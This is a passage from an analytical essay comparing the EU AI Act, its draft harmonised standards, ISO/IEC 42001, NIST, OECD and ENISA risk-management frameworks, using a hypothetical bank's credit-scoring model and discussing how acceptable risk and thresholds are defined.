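The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which excludes Article 17. However, the 2026 amendment also refers to a presumption for the provider duties, so lawmakers evidently expect EN 18286 to provide one for Article 17.

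### Where the other standards stand

The standards that matter most for the software itself are unfinished:

| Subject | Draft | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment and a vote in May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Under development in July 2026 |

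The July entries come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government overview that also lists separate drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026), gives 7 May as the start of a 12-week ballot on the risk standard. Germany collected public comments only from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). As of early December, no result seems to be public.

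CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) turns Article 9 into a procedure. The provider sets a policy and objective criteria for acceptable risk, looks for hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, applies controls in a fixed order of preference, and documents everything in a risk management file. One annex covers setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which is harder than setting them for injuries. The draft does not specify acceptable levels of risk, so even once the standard is finished, two providers could set different limits for wrong predictions about patients over eighty.

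### Why the ISO/IEC standards were not enough

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientists, discusses the characteristics that new standards would need. Citing ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk instead would have been quicker, since both existed before the act became law.

The international standards and the draft European standard differ in whose risk they manage. ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 in addressing the organisation's own risks. The European draft covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of effects on people, but lets the organisation decide how much weight to give it.

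The standardisation request concerns Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for each high-risk system, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation, which can exclude a control if it gives a valid reason. Under the act, a provider can't exclude human oversight even if its own risk assessment found no need for it.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, points out that no existing international standard covers some of the act's requirements, which concern areas without an established state of the art.

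The draft of EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a supplier certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can see which procedures it can reuse. However, the certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

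Sources give different dates for the regulation because it passed through several steps. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, the day it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

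The delay has effects beyond the extra months, because systems already on the market before the deadline get a grace period that lasts until their design changes significantly. If, in November 2027, a company lawfully sells the first copy of a program that sorts job applications, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers without meeting the new requirements. This gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline, and perhaps to put off improvements afterwards.

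### The case for binding rules

Patients don't choose the software that decides whether they see a specialist, and they may not know it exists. A patient who suspects unfair treatment would have trouble proving it. The European Commission makes a similar point about job applicants and people who claim benefits, noting that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached its result. Lawsuits therefore give suppliers a weak incentive to be careful, which is a good reason to require evidence before the software goes on sale.

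Competition is another reason to make risk management a legal requirement. Testing whether a system makes more errors for some age groups costs money, and a supplier that skips the tests can offer a lower price to a hospital that can't tell which systems were tested. If the law requires every supplier to test, a careful supplier no longer loses the contract because of the cost of testing. NIST accepts that its framework can't create the incentives that risk management needs.

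Existing product law doesn't adequately cover the risks of AI. A safety law written for lifts, for example, does little to address unrepresentative training data. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency among the risks inherent to AI, and argue that the act adds to the older product rules without duplicating them.

This argument strongly supports the principle but gives less reason to think these particular rules will work. No high-risk system has yet had to meet them, so there is no evidence that they have prevented harm.

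### Late standards and the cost of waiting

The standards were due in August 2025, but by April of that year CEN-CENELEC expected the work to run into 2026 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. This was the second missed deadline for that document, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. A draft was available by June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

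Smith defends the standards bodies by arguing that their committee is unusually large and diverse, that consensus takes time, and that harmonised standards have been late before. These reasons explain the delay fairly well, but they also suggest that the original timetable was unrealistic.

Critics also object to the cost. EU lawmakers partly conceded the point in the amending regulation, where they described the burden as heavier than expected and attributed this to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European Commission (2025) gave much the same explanation when it proposed the changes. If they are right, some of the cost comes from uncertainty and should fall as the standards appear, but the cost of testing and documentation will remain. Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, will be able to use a simplified documentation form.

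The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again. The Commission could then adopt "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. Otherwise, each provider would have to work out how to show that it complies.

### Delay without simplification

In a legal blog post, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. Raposo thinks the act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment doesn't solve this.

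For a supplier of listed systems, such as the specialist appointment software, this is largely right. The supplier gets 16 more months and perhaps a shorter form, but the substance of Article 9 is unchanged. Makers of regulated products gain more, because the definition of a safety component is narrower and the Commission must specify by August 2027 where an equivalent product rule can replace one of the act's requirements.

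By contrast, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. Duties that start in December 2027 won't protect a patient who loses a specialist appointment early that year because of a wrong prediction.

### Who writes the standards

A standard that gives a presumption of conformity largely determines what the law requires in practice, so it matters who writes it. In July 2025 a complainant told the European Ombudsman that the public can't see who sits on JTC 21, which interests they represent, or the minutes of working meetings. The complainant also said big technology companies dominate the work.

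The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration by the Commission, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open. Her requests are not binding.

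The Commission reviews every standard before citing it, and all of CEN-CENELEC's national members can comment on the drafts, but the rush to finish has weakened the second safeguard. Under the emergency measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins enough support in the comment round can skip the final vote, and the comments are then not addressed until the next version. If a patients' group finds a serious gap in the risk standard, the Commission could still cite the standard before the gap is fixed.

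## What each framework asks at each stage of one credit-scoring system

A hypothetical bank wants software to decide on consumer loans of up to €10,000. Its staff build a model from ten years of its own loans and from payment records bought from a credit bureau, and they plan to launch it in early 2028. The model has a weakness that nobody has noticed. It judges income by the last three months of account data, so a waiter who earns most of their income in summer looks poor in February.

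The bank decides to follow all five sets of rules, although only the AI Act binds it. The act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and the duties for that class will apply by 2028. The bank is both provider and deployer. CEN-CENELEC explained in the draft of EN 18286 that a company that develops a system in-house and uses it itself has put it into service.

These are the main provisions at each stage. In the ISO/IEC column, numbers that begin with A are controls from the annex of ISO/IEC 42001, and the others are clauses.

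| Stage | OECD | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | ENISA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Steps 1.1, 2.1, 2.2: set thresholds, look for risks, consult | Map 1.1, 1.5, 1.6: purpose, risk tolerance, requirements | 6.1.2, 6.1.4, A.6.2.2: assess risks and effects on people, specify requirements | Layer 1: list assets and threats | Art. 9(2): identify risks |
| Data | Step 3.1: check quality and sources | Map 2.3: representativeness, suitability | A.7.2 to A.7.6: quality, origin, preparation | Layer 2: guard against poisoning | Art. 10: representative data, bias checks |
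| Model building | Step 3.1: keep records that make outputs traceable | Map 2.1, Measure 2.9: methods, explanation | A.6.2.3: document the design | Layer 2: secure the components | Arts. 11, 12, 14: documentation, logs, human oversight |
| Testing and validation | Step 2.2: review test results | Measure 1.1, 2.1 to 2.13: choose metrics, test, document | A.6.2.4: define measures and criteria | Layer 2: test security | Art. 9(6) to (8): test against thresholds set in advance |
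| Deployment | Step 3.1: response plan, gradual release | Govern 2.3, Manage 1.1: decide whether to proceed | 6.1.3, A.6.2.5: accept residual risk, plan the release | No release decision | Arts. 27, 43, 47, 49: assess rights and conformity, declare, register |
| Operation and monitoring | Steps 4, 5: track results, communicate | Measure 2.4, 3.1; Manage 4.3: monitor, report incidents | 9.1, A.6.2.6, A.8.4: monitor, tell users about incidents | Layer 2: keep reassessing risk | Arts. 26, 72, 73: monitor, report serious incidents |
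| Retirement | Step 1.2: have a process | Govern 1.7, Manage 2.4: phase out safely, be able to deactivate | No separate control | Named only as an aim | Art. 18: keep documents for ten years |
| Remedy, at any stage | Step 6: restore people's situation | Measure 3.3, Manage 4.1: appeals | A.8.3: a way to report harm | None | Arts. 85, 86: complaint, explanation |

### Planning and design: who gets a say

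At this stage, the frameworks differ most on whom the bank has to consult. Under Step 2.2, the OECD expects a company to consult people the system may affect, before and during the project. If the bank can't reach them directly, it can turn to independent experts, trade unions or civil society groups. For the loan model, that could mean a debt advice centre or the hotel workers' union, and either might well ask how the model treats hotel workers' income in February.

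NIST is less definite. Under Map 1.6, the bank collects the system's requirements from "relevant AI actors", a term NIST takes from the OECD for those who play an active role in the lifecycle. A loan officer clearly counts, but a loan applicant may not. Some other subcategories mention affected communities, but under Measure 1.3 the bank consults them only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a bank with a high tolerance could decide it doesn't need to.

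ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to determine which of applicants' needs are relevant and to assess the system's effects on applicants (clauses 4.2 and 6.1.4). The bank's staff could do both without meeting an applicant. Article 9 of the AI Act likewise requires the bank to identify foreseeable risks to applicants, but not to consult them. CEN-CENELEC's procedures for consultation on fundamental rights are optional because they are in an informative annex of the draft.

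For AI security, Polemi and Praça want security specialists to work with data scientists, social scientists, psychologists and lawyers, a wider range of experts than most projects have.

Under NIST's framework, the bank should examine the model's expected benefits (Map 3.1) and the financial and other harm its errors could cause (Map 3.2) before it decides whether to build it. The OECD also suggests weighing benefits when a company chooses how to reduce a risk. The AI Act requires the bank to control the loan model's risks, but not to show that the model is worth having.

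### Data: what the bank has to know

As is common in credit scoring, the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so it does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If loan officers used to turn seasonal workers away, the data will include few of them.

Article 10 of the AI Act is the most demanding provision here. The bank must use representative data, check them for bias, and know where they came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, such as that three months of income show whether a person can repay. A colleague who sees that assumption in writing might object to it.

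NIST asks for something similar. Map 2.3 covers whether data is representative and suitable, as well as "construct validation", or checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to. But to meet it, the bank need only identify and document these matters. It could record that the data includes few seasonal workers, leave the data unchanged, and still claim Map 2.3. Under the act, it would have to correct the problem or be ready to defend the data to an authority.

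ISO/IEC 42001 has five controls on data. Under these, the bank sets its own quality requirements, has to meet them, and records where the data came from. An auditor could more easily fault the bank for failing to meet its requirements than for setting weak ones.

The OECD adds questions about how producing the data affected other people. The bank should find out whether the credit bureau collected its records lawfully and, if anyone labelled data by hand, what their working conditions were. In Step 1.3, the OECD suggests screening suppliers before signing a contract.

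ENISA's framework guards against poisoned data, such as false repayment records from a loan broker who wants more customers approved. The waiter's records are genuine, so they would pass its checks.

### Model building: documents and features

Most of the requirements at this stage are for documents, but the AI Act also requires the system to have certain features. The loan model must log events automatically (Article 12), and staff must be able to override it (Article 14). NIST's Map 2.1 and control A.6.2.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 call for a description of the method and the design. The OECD suggests keeping the data sources, code, parameters and computing requirements so that the bank can reproduce an output later, for example if the waiter complains a year after the refusal.

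Explanation is harder because the bank has to plan for it while it can still change the model. The OECD suggests that a company could explain why two similar-looking cases had different results. The waiter, for example, might ask why an office clerk with the same yearly income got the loan. The OECD also concedes that requiring explanations can make some systems less accurate and more expensive, especially for small firms. NIST's Measure 2.9 calls for the bank to explain the model and interpret its output in context, but doesn't specify who should receive the explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act gives the waiter a right to ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the model's role in it.

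Polemi and Praça add two security concerns. One is that a flaw in an open-source library can compromise any model that uses it. The other is that "no-code" tools let people without training build a model in minutes. If every employee can do this, they argue, nobody will be able to check all the results for bias or privacy problems. A bank might control its official loan model well but overlook a second one that the marketing department built to decide who receives loan offers.

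### Testing: whether the limits come first

Suppose the bank tests the model on past borrowers who repaid in full and finds that it would have refused 6% of them overall, but 21% of those with seasonal jobs.

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires the bank to choose its metrics and thresholds before the test. If it had capped each occupational group's rate of wrong refusals at twice the overall rate, the limit would be 12% and the model would fail. If it had set no limit for occupations, the 21% would not exceed any threshold. The act doesn't require this metric, so a bank that never considered seasonal work could pass its own test.

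NIST describes the testing in more detail, though it doesn't ask for thresholds to be set before each test. Measure 2.3 calls for tests in conditions like those of real use. That would help here, because a test on applications from July would make the waiter look well paid. The bank also documents the risks it can't or won't measure, under Measure 1.1, and evaluates the tests themselves, under Measure 2.13. I expect the list of unmeasured risks to be among the project's more useful documents, since it shows readers where not to rely on the results.

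ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to define its validation measures and the criteria for using them (A.6.2.4), but it too sets no minimum score. The OECD asks for some evidence that the testing tools work, and suggests letting some stakeholders take part in tests or review them.

Polemi and Praça describe the "test oracle problem" in security testing, which is the difficulty of marking an AI system's answer as right or wrong when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Credit scoring has the same problem, because the bank can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The bank's figure of 21% comes only from seasonal workers whom loan officers once accepted, and the rate among all creditworthy seasonal workers could be quite different.

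### Deployment: who approves the release

Under all five, the bank approves its own model, though bank supervisors may ask for more.

The AI Act comes closest to requiring outside approval, but for credit scoring it lets the provider, here the bank, assess conformity itself (Article 43). The bank then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the model in the EU database. Before first use, the bank must also assess the model's effects on fundamental rights, because Article 27 covers private lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness.

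NIST asks for a decision on whether deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) and expects executives to take responsibility for the risks (Govern 2.3). ISO/IEC 42001 is more specific about sign-off and requires an authorised manager to accept the residual risk. ISO/IEC 42005, the companion standard on impact assessment, also has a clause on approval. *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 to NIST AI RMF (1.0)* (2025), from the American information technology standards committee INCITS, pairs that clause with NIST's outcomes on accountability.

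The OECD doesn't say who should give approval, but it gives the most practical advice on what to prepare. Before release, the bank should write a response plan that states which events would make it correct or withdraw the model, who is on the response team, what each member may decide, and whether the plan is binding. For the loan model, one such event could be a rise in refusals for any occupation. If the bank suspends the model, it should test the model extensively before using it again, ideally with outsiders involved.

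### Operation: who hears about a problem

In March a debt advice centre tells the bank that it has seen dozens of hotel workers who were refused credit. The bank checks and finds that the centre is right.

Whether the bank must report the refusals under the AI Act depends on who the refused workers are. The Act requires reports of serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the refusals fall mainly on migrants, for example, they may be unlawful discrimination, and the bank would normally have 15 days to tell the authority under Article 73. If they don't fall on any protected group, they may be unfair but not reportable. A deployer must also inform the provider of a serious incident, but that duty has little effect here because the bank is both.

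Under NIST's Manage 4.3, the bank would tell affected communities about incidents and errors, but would have no deadline for doing so. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a plan for telling the system's users, here the bank's own staff, about incidents (A.8.4), and a way for outsiders to report harm (A.8.3). The debt advice centre could use that channel, but the standard doesn't require the bank to reply.

The OECD lists the most groups to inform: affected communities, governments, workers, unions, civil society and researchers. It also distinguishes an incident, in which harm has occurred, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. If an analyst had spotted the February problem the previous autumn, it would have been a hazard. Article 73 wouldn't yet have required a report, but the bank would still have had to address the risk under Article 9.

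ENISA advises reassessing risk continuously and combining this with anomaly detection. An anomaly detector might detect a jump in refusals every winter, but only if someone had set it to monitor refusals as well as attacks.

### Remedy and retirement

The waiter has meanwhile borrowed from a more expensive lender. Only the OECD asks the bank to remedy this harm. Under Step 6, the bank should try to restore the waiter's situation because it caused the harm. It could, for example, offer the loan on the original terms and pay the extra interest. If wrong records from the credit bureau had contributed, the bureau would be responsible for remedying its share of the harm.

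NIST asks for ways to appeal results (Measure 3.3) and override them (Manage 4.1). The waiter could get a new decision this way, but not compensation for the interest. The AI Act gives the waiter a right to an explanation and a right to complain to an authority, and it requires the bank to correct a system that breaks the rules. Compensation would have to come from other law, such as discrimination or consumer credit law.

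Five years after the launch, the bank replaces the model. Under Article 18 of the act, it must keep the technical documentation until 2038, ten years after it put the model into service. It doesn't have to keep a working copy of the model, so it might be unable to rerun an old decision that a customer challenges. NIST calls for a safe procedure for phasing systems out, and the OECD suggests the same, but neither explains what the procedure should contain.

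A rough count suggests that retirement and remedy get less attention than planning and testing. NIST has 13 subcategories on evaluating a system under Measure 2 alone, but of its 72 subcategories, three mention taking a system out of use and two mention appeals. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286 has headings for design, validation, data, changes, monitoring and serious incidents, but none for retirement or remedy. Polemi and Praça set out to cover every stage from concept to decommissioning, but they include no security controls for decommissioning.

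Even the OECD covers remedy only briefly. It gives two numbered examples for Step 6, on remedy, and a box of further options, compared with 28 numbered examples for Step 1, on policies and management. Its comparison tables show the same pattern across other frameworks, with 15 to 18 entries for each of the first five steps and seven for remedy.

Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one sentence can require a lot of work. Retirement may also need fewer words, because switching a model off is usually simpler than testing it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to remedy, because the bank would have to find refused applicants who never complained, work out what each one lost, and decide how far back to go.

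### How much the frameworks overlap

People who work with these texts often say that they largely overlap, and there is decent support for this. In its 2023 mapping, *Common Guideposts to Promote Interoperability in AI Risk Management*, the OECD reported that the frameworks share the high-level steps of the usual risk management cycle. The 2026 guidance adds a table for each of its six steps that lists related provisions in other texts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also found "significant commonalities" among several frameworks, although some were more specific than others.

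NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists more than ten crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework with those of another. In January 2023, NIST itself made the one that covers the OECD's AI Principles. It compares the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, and covers the AI Act only as a proposal. The current crosswalks to ISO/IEC standards come from two outside contributors, INCITS and Microsoft.

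Some of the agreement between the frameworks is weak evidence that separate groups of experts reached the same view, because the drafters borrowed from one another. The OECD's example on retirement is almost word for word NIST's Govern 1.7, and both illustrate a system requirement with the same sentence, "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". Agreement between NIST and the lifecycle standards is somewhat better evidence. According to INCITS's *Crosswalk between NIST AI RMF 1.0 and ISO/IEC 5338 and ISO/IEC 5339* (2024), the standards' drafters and NIST worked independently, though they shared some foundations in ISO/IEC's standard on AI terms.

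A crosswalk shows that two provisions concern a similar topic. It doesn't show that they are equally strict, or that a company which meets one has met the other. Microsoft's crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts, has three good examples:

- It pairs NIST's evaluation of fairness and bias (Measure 2.11) with the two controls on assessing effects on people and society. The bank could satisfy those controls with a written assessment and never calculate the 21%.
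- It pairs the process for appeals (Measure 3.3) with controls on user documentation, incident communication and external reporting. None of these gives the waiter a second decision.
- It pairs retirement (Govern 1.7) with the control on operation and monitoring, because there is no closer match.

Other crosswalks are too coarse to settle such questions. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), for example, matches clauses of the ISO/IEC risk guidance with whole NIST functions.

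The OECD states that its tables are "not an equivalency framework", and NIST warns that listing a crosswalk implies neither endorsement nor full coverage. Problems arise when a company treats a filled-in crosswalk as proof of compliance. Readers may also struggle to check a crosswalk because the ISO/IEC texts cost money.

For the loan model, the frameworks mostly cover the same topics from planning to monitoring, though ENISA's is a partial exception because it concentrates on security. They do not overlap on the points that matter most to the waiter: whether anyone had to ask seasonal workers, whether the bank had to set a limit before the test, who had to be told about the refusals, and who pays for the more expensive loan.

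### One file for all five

The overlap is still useful, because the bank doesn't need five separate sets of paperwork. One file could hold most of the evidence:

- the purpose of the model, the people it affects and the bank's legal roles
- the origin of the data, their gaps, and the assumptions behind them
- an assessment of risks to applicants, kept apart from risks to the bank
- a test plan, dated before the tests, with results for each group and a list of what the bank couldn't measure
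- the release decision, the residual risks and the name of whoever accepted them
- a log of monitoring, complaints, incidents and changes to the model

This works only if each document meets the most demanding version of the requirement. A test report without thresholds might be enough for NIST, but the bank can't satisfy Article 9 by adding thresholds afterwards, so it needs to write them down at the start.

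Other documents serve mainly one framework. For the AI Act, the bank needs technical documentation with the prescribed contents, the declaration of conformity, the registration, the fundamental rights assessment, and any reports to the authority. For an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it needs a defined scope, a statement of applicability, internal audits and management reviews. Some of this can also support the bank's quality system under the act, since CEN-CENELEC doesn't require a separate one.

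ENISA's framework calls for security tests and a list of assets and threats. The bank should leave the details of both out of anything it publishes under the OECD framework, which accepts security as a reason to withhold information. NIST's framework takes the least extra work, mostly an index matching the bank's documents to the framework's subcategories.

Under the OECD framework, the bank needs records of consultation, checks on the credit bureau and a procedure for remedy. The other four frameworks provide little it could use for that procedure beyond complaints, explanations and appeals, so the bank would have to work out for itself how to find the waiters it refused credit and what to pay them.

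## Whose risk counts, and how much is acceptable

Before a bank can judge whether its loan model is safe enough, it has to decide what counts as a risk and how much risk is too much. The frameworks differ on both.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect can be a gain or a loss. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI framework, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. The AI Act's definition is similar but covers only harm, while the OECD uses "risk" to mean adverse impacts.

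| Text | What risk is | What an assessor counts for a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | Anything that affects the bank's goals, such as lost profit, fines or bad press |
| NIST | The probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad | Consequences for applicants, groups and society as well as for the bank |
| AI Act | The probability of harm and the severity of that harm | Harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights |
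| OECD | Actual and potential adverse impacts on people, the planet and society | Harm to applicants and to others along the value chain, including harm that has already happened |

ISO and the IEC have a second definition of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives Guide 51 priority over ISO 31000 for the most capable AI models, where the main aim is to protect human life. The AI Act's definition is much closer to Guide 51 than to ISO 31000.

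### 1,400 wrong refusals

Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people apply to the bank in a year, and the model wrongly refuses some of them. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 800 (1%) | 600 (3%) | 1,400 |
| Lost profit at €200 each | €160,000 | €120,000 | €280,000 |

The bank's board tolerates losses of up to €1 million a year from wrong refusals, so the model passes easily.

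We can learn almost nothing about group B from this result. If nothing changed for group A, the model could wrongly refuse 4,200 people in group B, or 21% of the group, before the bank reached its limit. The calculation also values each refusal at €200 because that is what the bank loses. An applicant who has to use a more expensive lender might pay €300 in extra interest, and one who can't borrow at all might be unable to buy the car they need for work.

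The choice of definition can change what the bank does. Suppose better data on group B would cost €150,000 a year and cut the rate of wrong refusals from 3% to 1%. That would spare 400 people and recover €80,000 in profit, so a bank that counts only its own losses wouldn't buy the data. If it also counts €300 for each person spared, the benefit rises to €200,000 and the data are worth buying.

Counting applicants' losses still doesn't show whether the model wrongly refuses one group more often than the other. If it wrongly refused 1.4% of each group, it would refuse 1,120 people in group A and 280 in group B. The total would again be 1,400, so a method that only adds up harm couldn't distinguish this case from the first one. To detect possible discrimination, the bank also has to compare the groups' rates of wrongful refusal.

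### Whether an impact assessment can bind the bank

Defenders of the ISO approach can fairly reply that ISO 31000 doesn't limit objectives to profit. The bank could make equal treatment one of its objectives, and the threefold rate would then be a risk under the standard's definition. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a certified bank to consider the results of its impact assessment, so it can't consider only the €280,000.

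After assessing a system's impact, a certified organization decides what to do using criteria that it chose itself. Suppose two certified banks use the same model, and their impact assessments both find that it wrongly refuses one group of applicants three times as often as another. The first bank decided in advance that no group's rate of wrong refusals may be more than twice another's. The model fails that test, so an auditor can object if the bank launches it without treating the risk. The second bank decided in advance to accept any harm to applicants that it rates below "severe". It records the disparity, rates the harm "moderate", and has a manager accept the residual risk. An auditor can check that the second bank followed its own method, but would have little basis for rejecting the outcome.

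So the assessment can bind a bank only through a rule the bank wrote. The record is still useful, because the second bank may later have to explain to a court or supervisor why it thought "moderate" was right. If group B is an ethnic minority, the refusals may also be unlawful discrimination, whatever the bank's criteria.

### Who sets the limit

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition fits a bank risking its own money better than a bank wrongly refusing applicants, who bear most of the risk while the bank decides how much they should bear. NIST does recognise that residual risk directly affects users and communities. Where no rules on tolerance exist, it tells organisations to define a "reasonable" one. It also accepts that a risk management framework may not be ready to use where people can't yet specify a tolerance.

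The €1 million limit resembles risk-bearing capacity, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as the risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. A large bank could wrongly refuse a great many people before endangering its stability. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a supplement to NIST's framework, recommends that limits also reflect broadly recognised notions of unacceptable risk. Those notions would at least give outsiders something to compare with the bank's own figure.

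The AI Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but does not define "acceptable". The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, especially on a narrow reading, and argued for a reasonableness test. The final text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 9*, uses "technically feasible" instead, but does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, or by what measure.

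Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this through a safety engineering principle called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this interpretation, a provider must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth, and must be able to justify stopping there. The better data on group B would cost the bank €70,000 a year after the recovered profit, or €175 for each person spared. That isn't grossly disproportionate to the €300 each of them would otherwise lose, so the bank would have to buy the data. However, the words "technically feasible" don't mention cost, and a strict authority might demand more than ALARP does.

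*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes weighing an application's benefits against its possible harm to rights, much as medical device regulators already do. The loan model might approve thousands of people whom loan officers used to turn away, and it seems reasonable to count that in its favour. But if the benefits go mostly to group A, the bank would be using that group's gains to offset another group's losses.

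The OECD sets no limit. It asks the bank to rank its harms and show progress in reducing them against targets with deadlines. The advantage is that the bank can never declare the refusal of 600 people acceptable and forget about them. But the bank can't tell from the ranking whether the model is good enough to launch on Monday, and wrong refusals could stay near the bottom of a long list for years.

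### Better than what came before

The bank might argue that its loan officers used to refuse 5% of creditworthy people in group B, so 3% is progress. Developers of the most capable AI models often make a similar argument using what Ziosi and colleagues call marginal risk, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline. European transport regulation has a comparable principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones.

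This is a sensible minimum when software first replaces people, but it works less well later if the baseline moves. When each developer compares its new model with a competitor's latest one, every model can be slightly riskier than the last and still look acceptable, while the total risk keeps rising.

A related principle allows a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another. Suppose an update prevents 500 wrong refusals in group A but causes 300 more in group B. The bank could call this an improvement because the total falls by 200. The AI Act restricts such trade-offs by requiring the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall. But a bank that lists "wrong refusal" as a single hazard for all applicants could still average across the groups, so the authority should check how the bank defined its hazards.

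### The case for numerical limits

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a numerical limit. If the law capped each group's rate of wrong refusals at 2%, the loan model would fail, and the bank couldn't avoid that by calling the harm "moderate". Other industries use numerical limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In aviation, the regulator sets numerical safety targets.

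Risk limits expressed only in words are hard to apply consistently. Some AI developers promise not to release a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that this phrase identifies the right danger but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance because terms such as "acceptable" were "vague and discretionary". It recommends stating the maximum risk as a probability and a severity, for example in deaths or economic damage. It also points out that a company that considers the science too immature to state a tolerance will still operate with an unstated one.

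Researchers have proposed ways to calculate such limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets out what it would take to turn verbal thresholds into measurable ones that others can test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) starts from the harm people could do by misusing a model. It proposes choosing representative scenarios, estimating the harm without AI and the additional harm with it, and linking the additional harm to something measurable, such as a benchmark score. This should allow comparisons between companies, outside audits and eventually enforcement.

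### Rights have no natural unit

Lost privacy is harder to count than lost loans. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission said that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes have to put a sum on such harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites a case in which the EU's court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Few people would conclude from such an award that a bank may breach someone's privacy whenever it expects to earn more than it would owe in damages.

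Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights instead of assigning each one a value. An assessor can often say that one interference is worse than another without saying by how much. Courts do something similar when they decide that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. A large set of such decisions would show how courts weigh different rights.

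The bank can use a ranking to set some limits but not others. It could make it a rule to accept nothing ranked "high", and an outsider could check whether it followed the rule if the bank had defined "high" with examples. It shouldn't multiply the ranks by probabilities, because a harm ranked 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one ranked 2. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are.

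### Rare harms and convenient estimates

When harms are rare, a company can get a low estimate of risk by choosing a convenient method, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". A company could do this in several ways with the loan model.

The bank could make the risk look small by choosing which event to measure. Suppose each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing an applicant's financial records to a stranger. If the bank makes 100,000 independent decisions a year, the chance of at least one exposure that year is about 63%.

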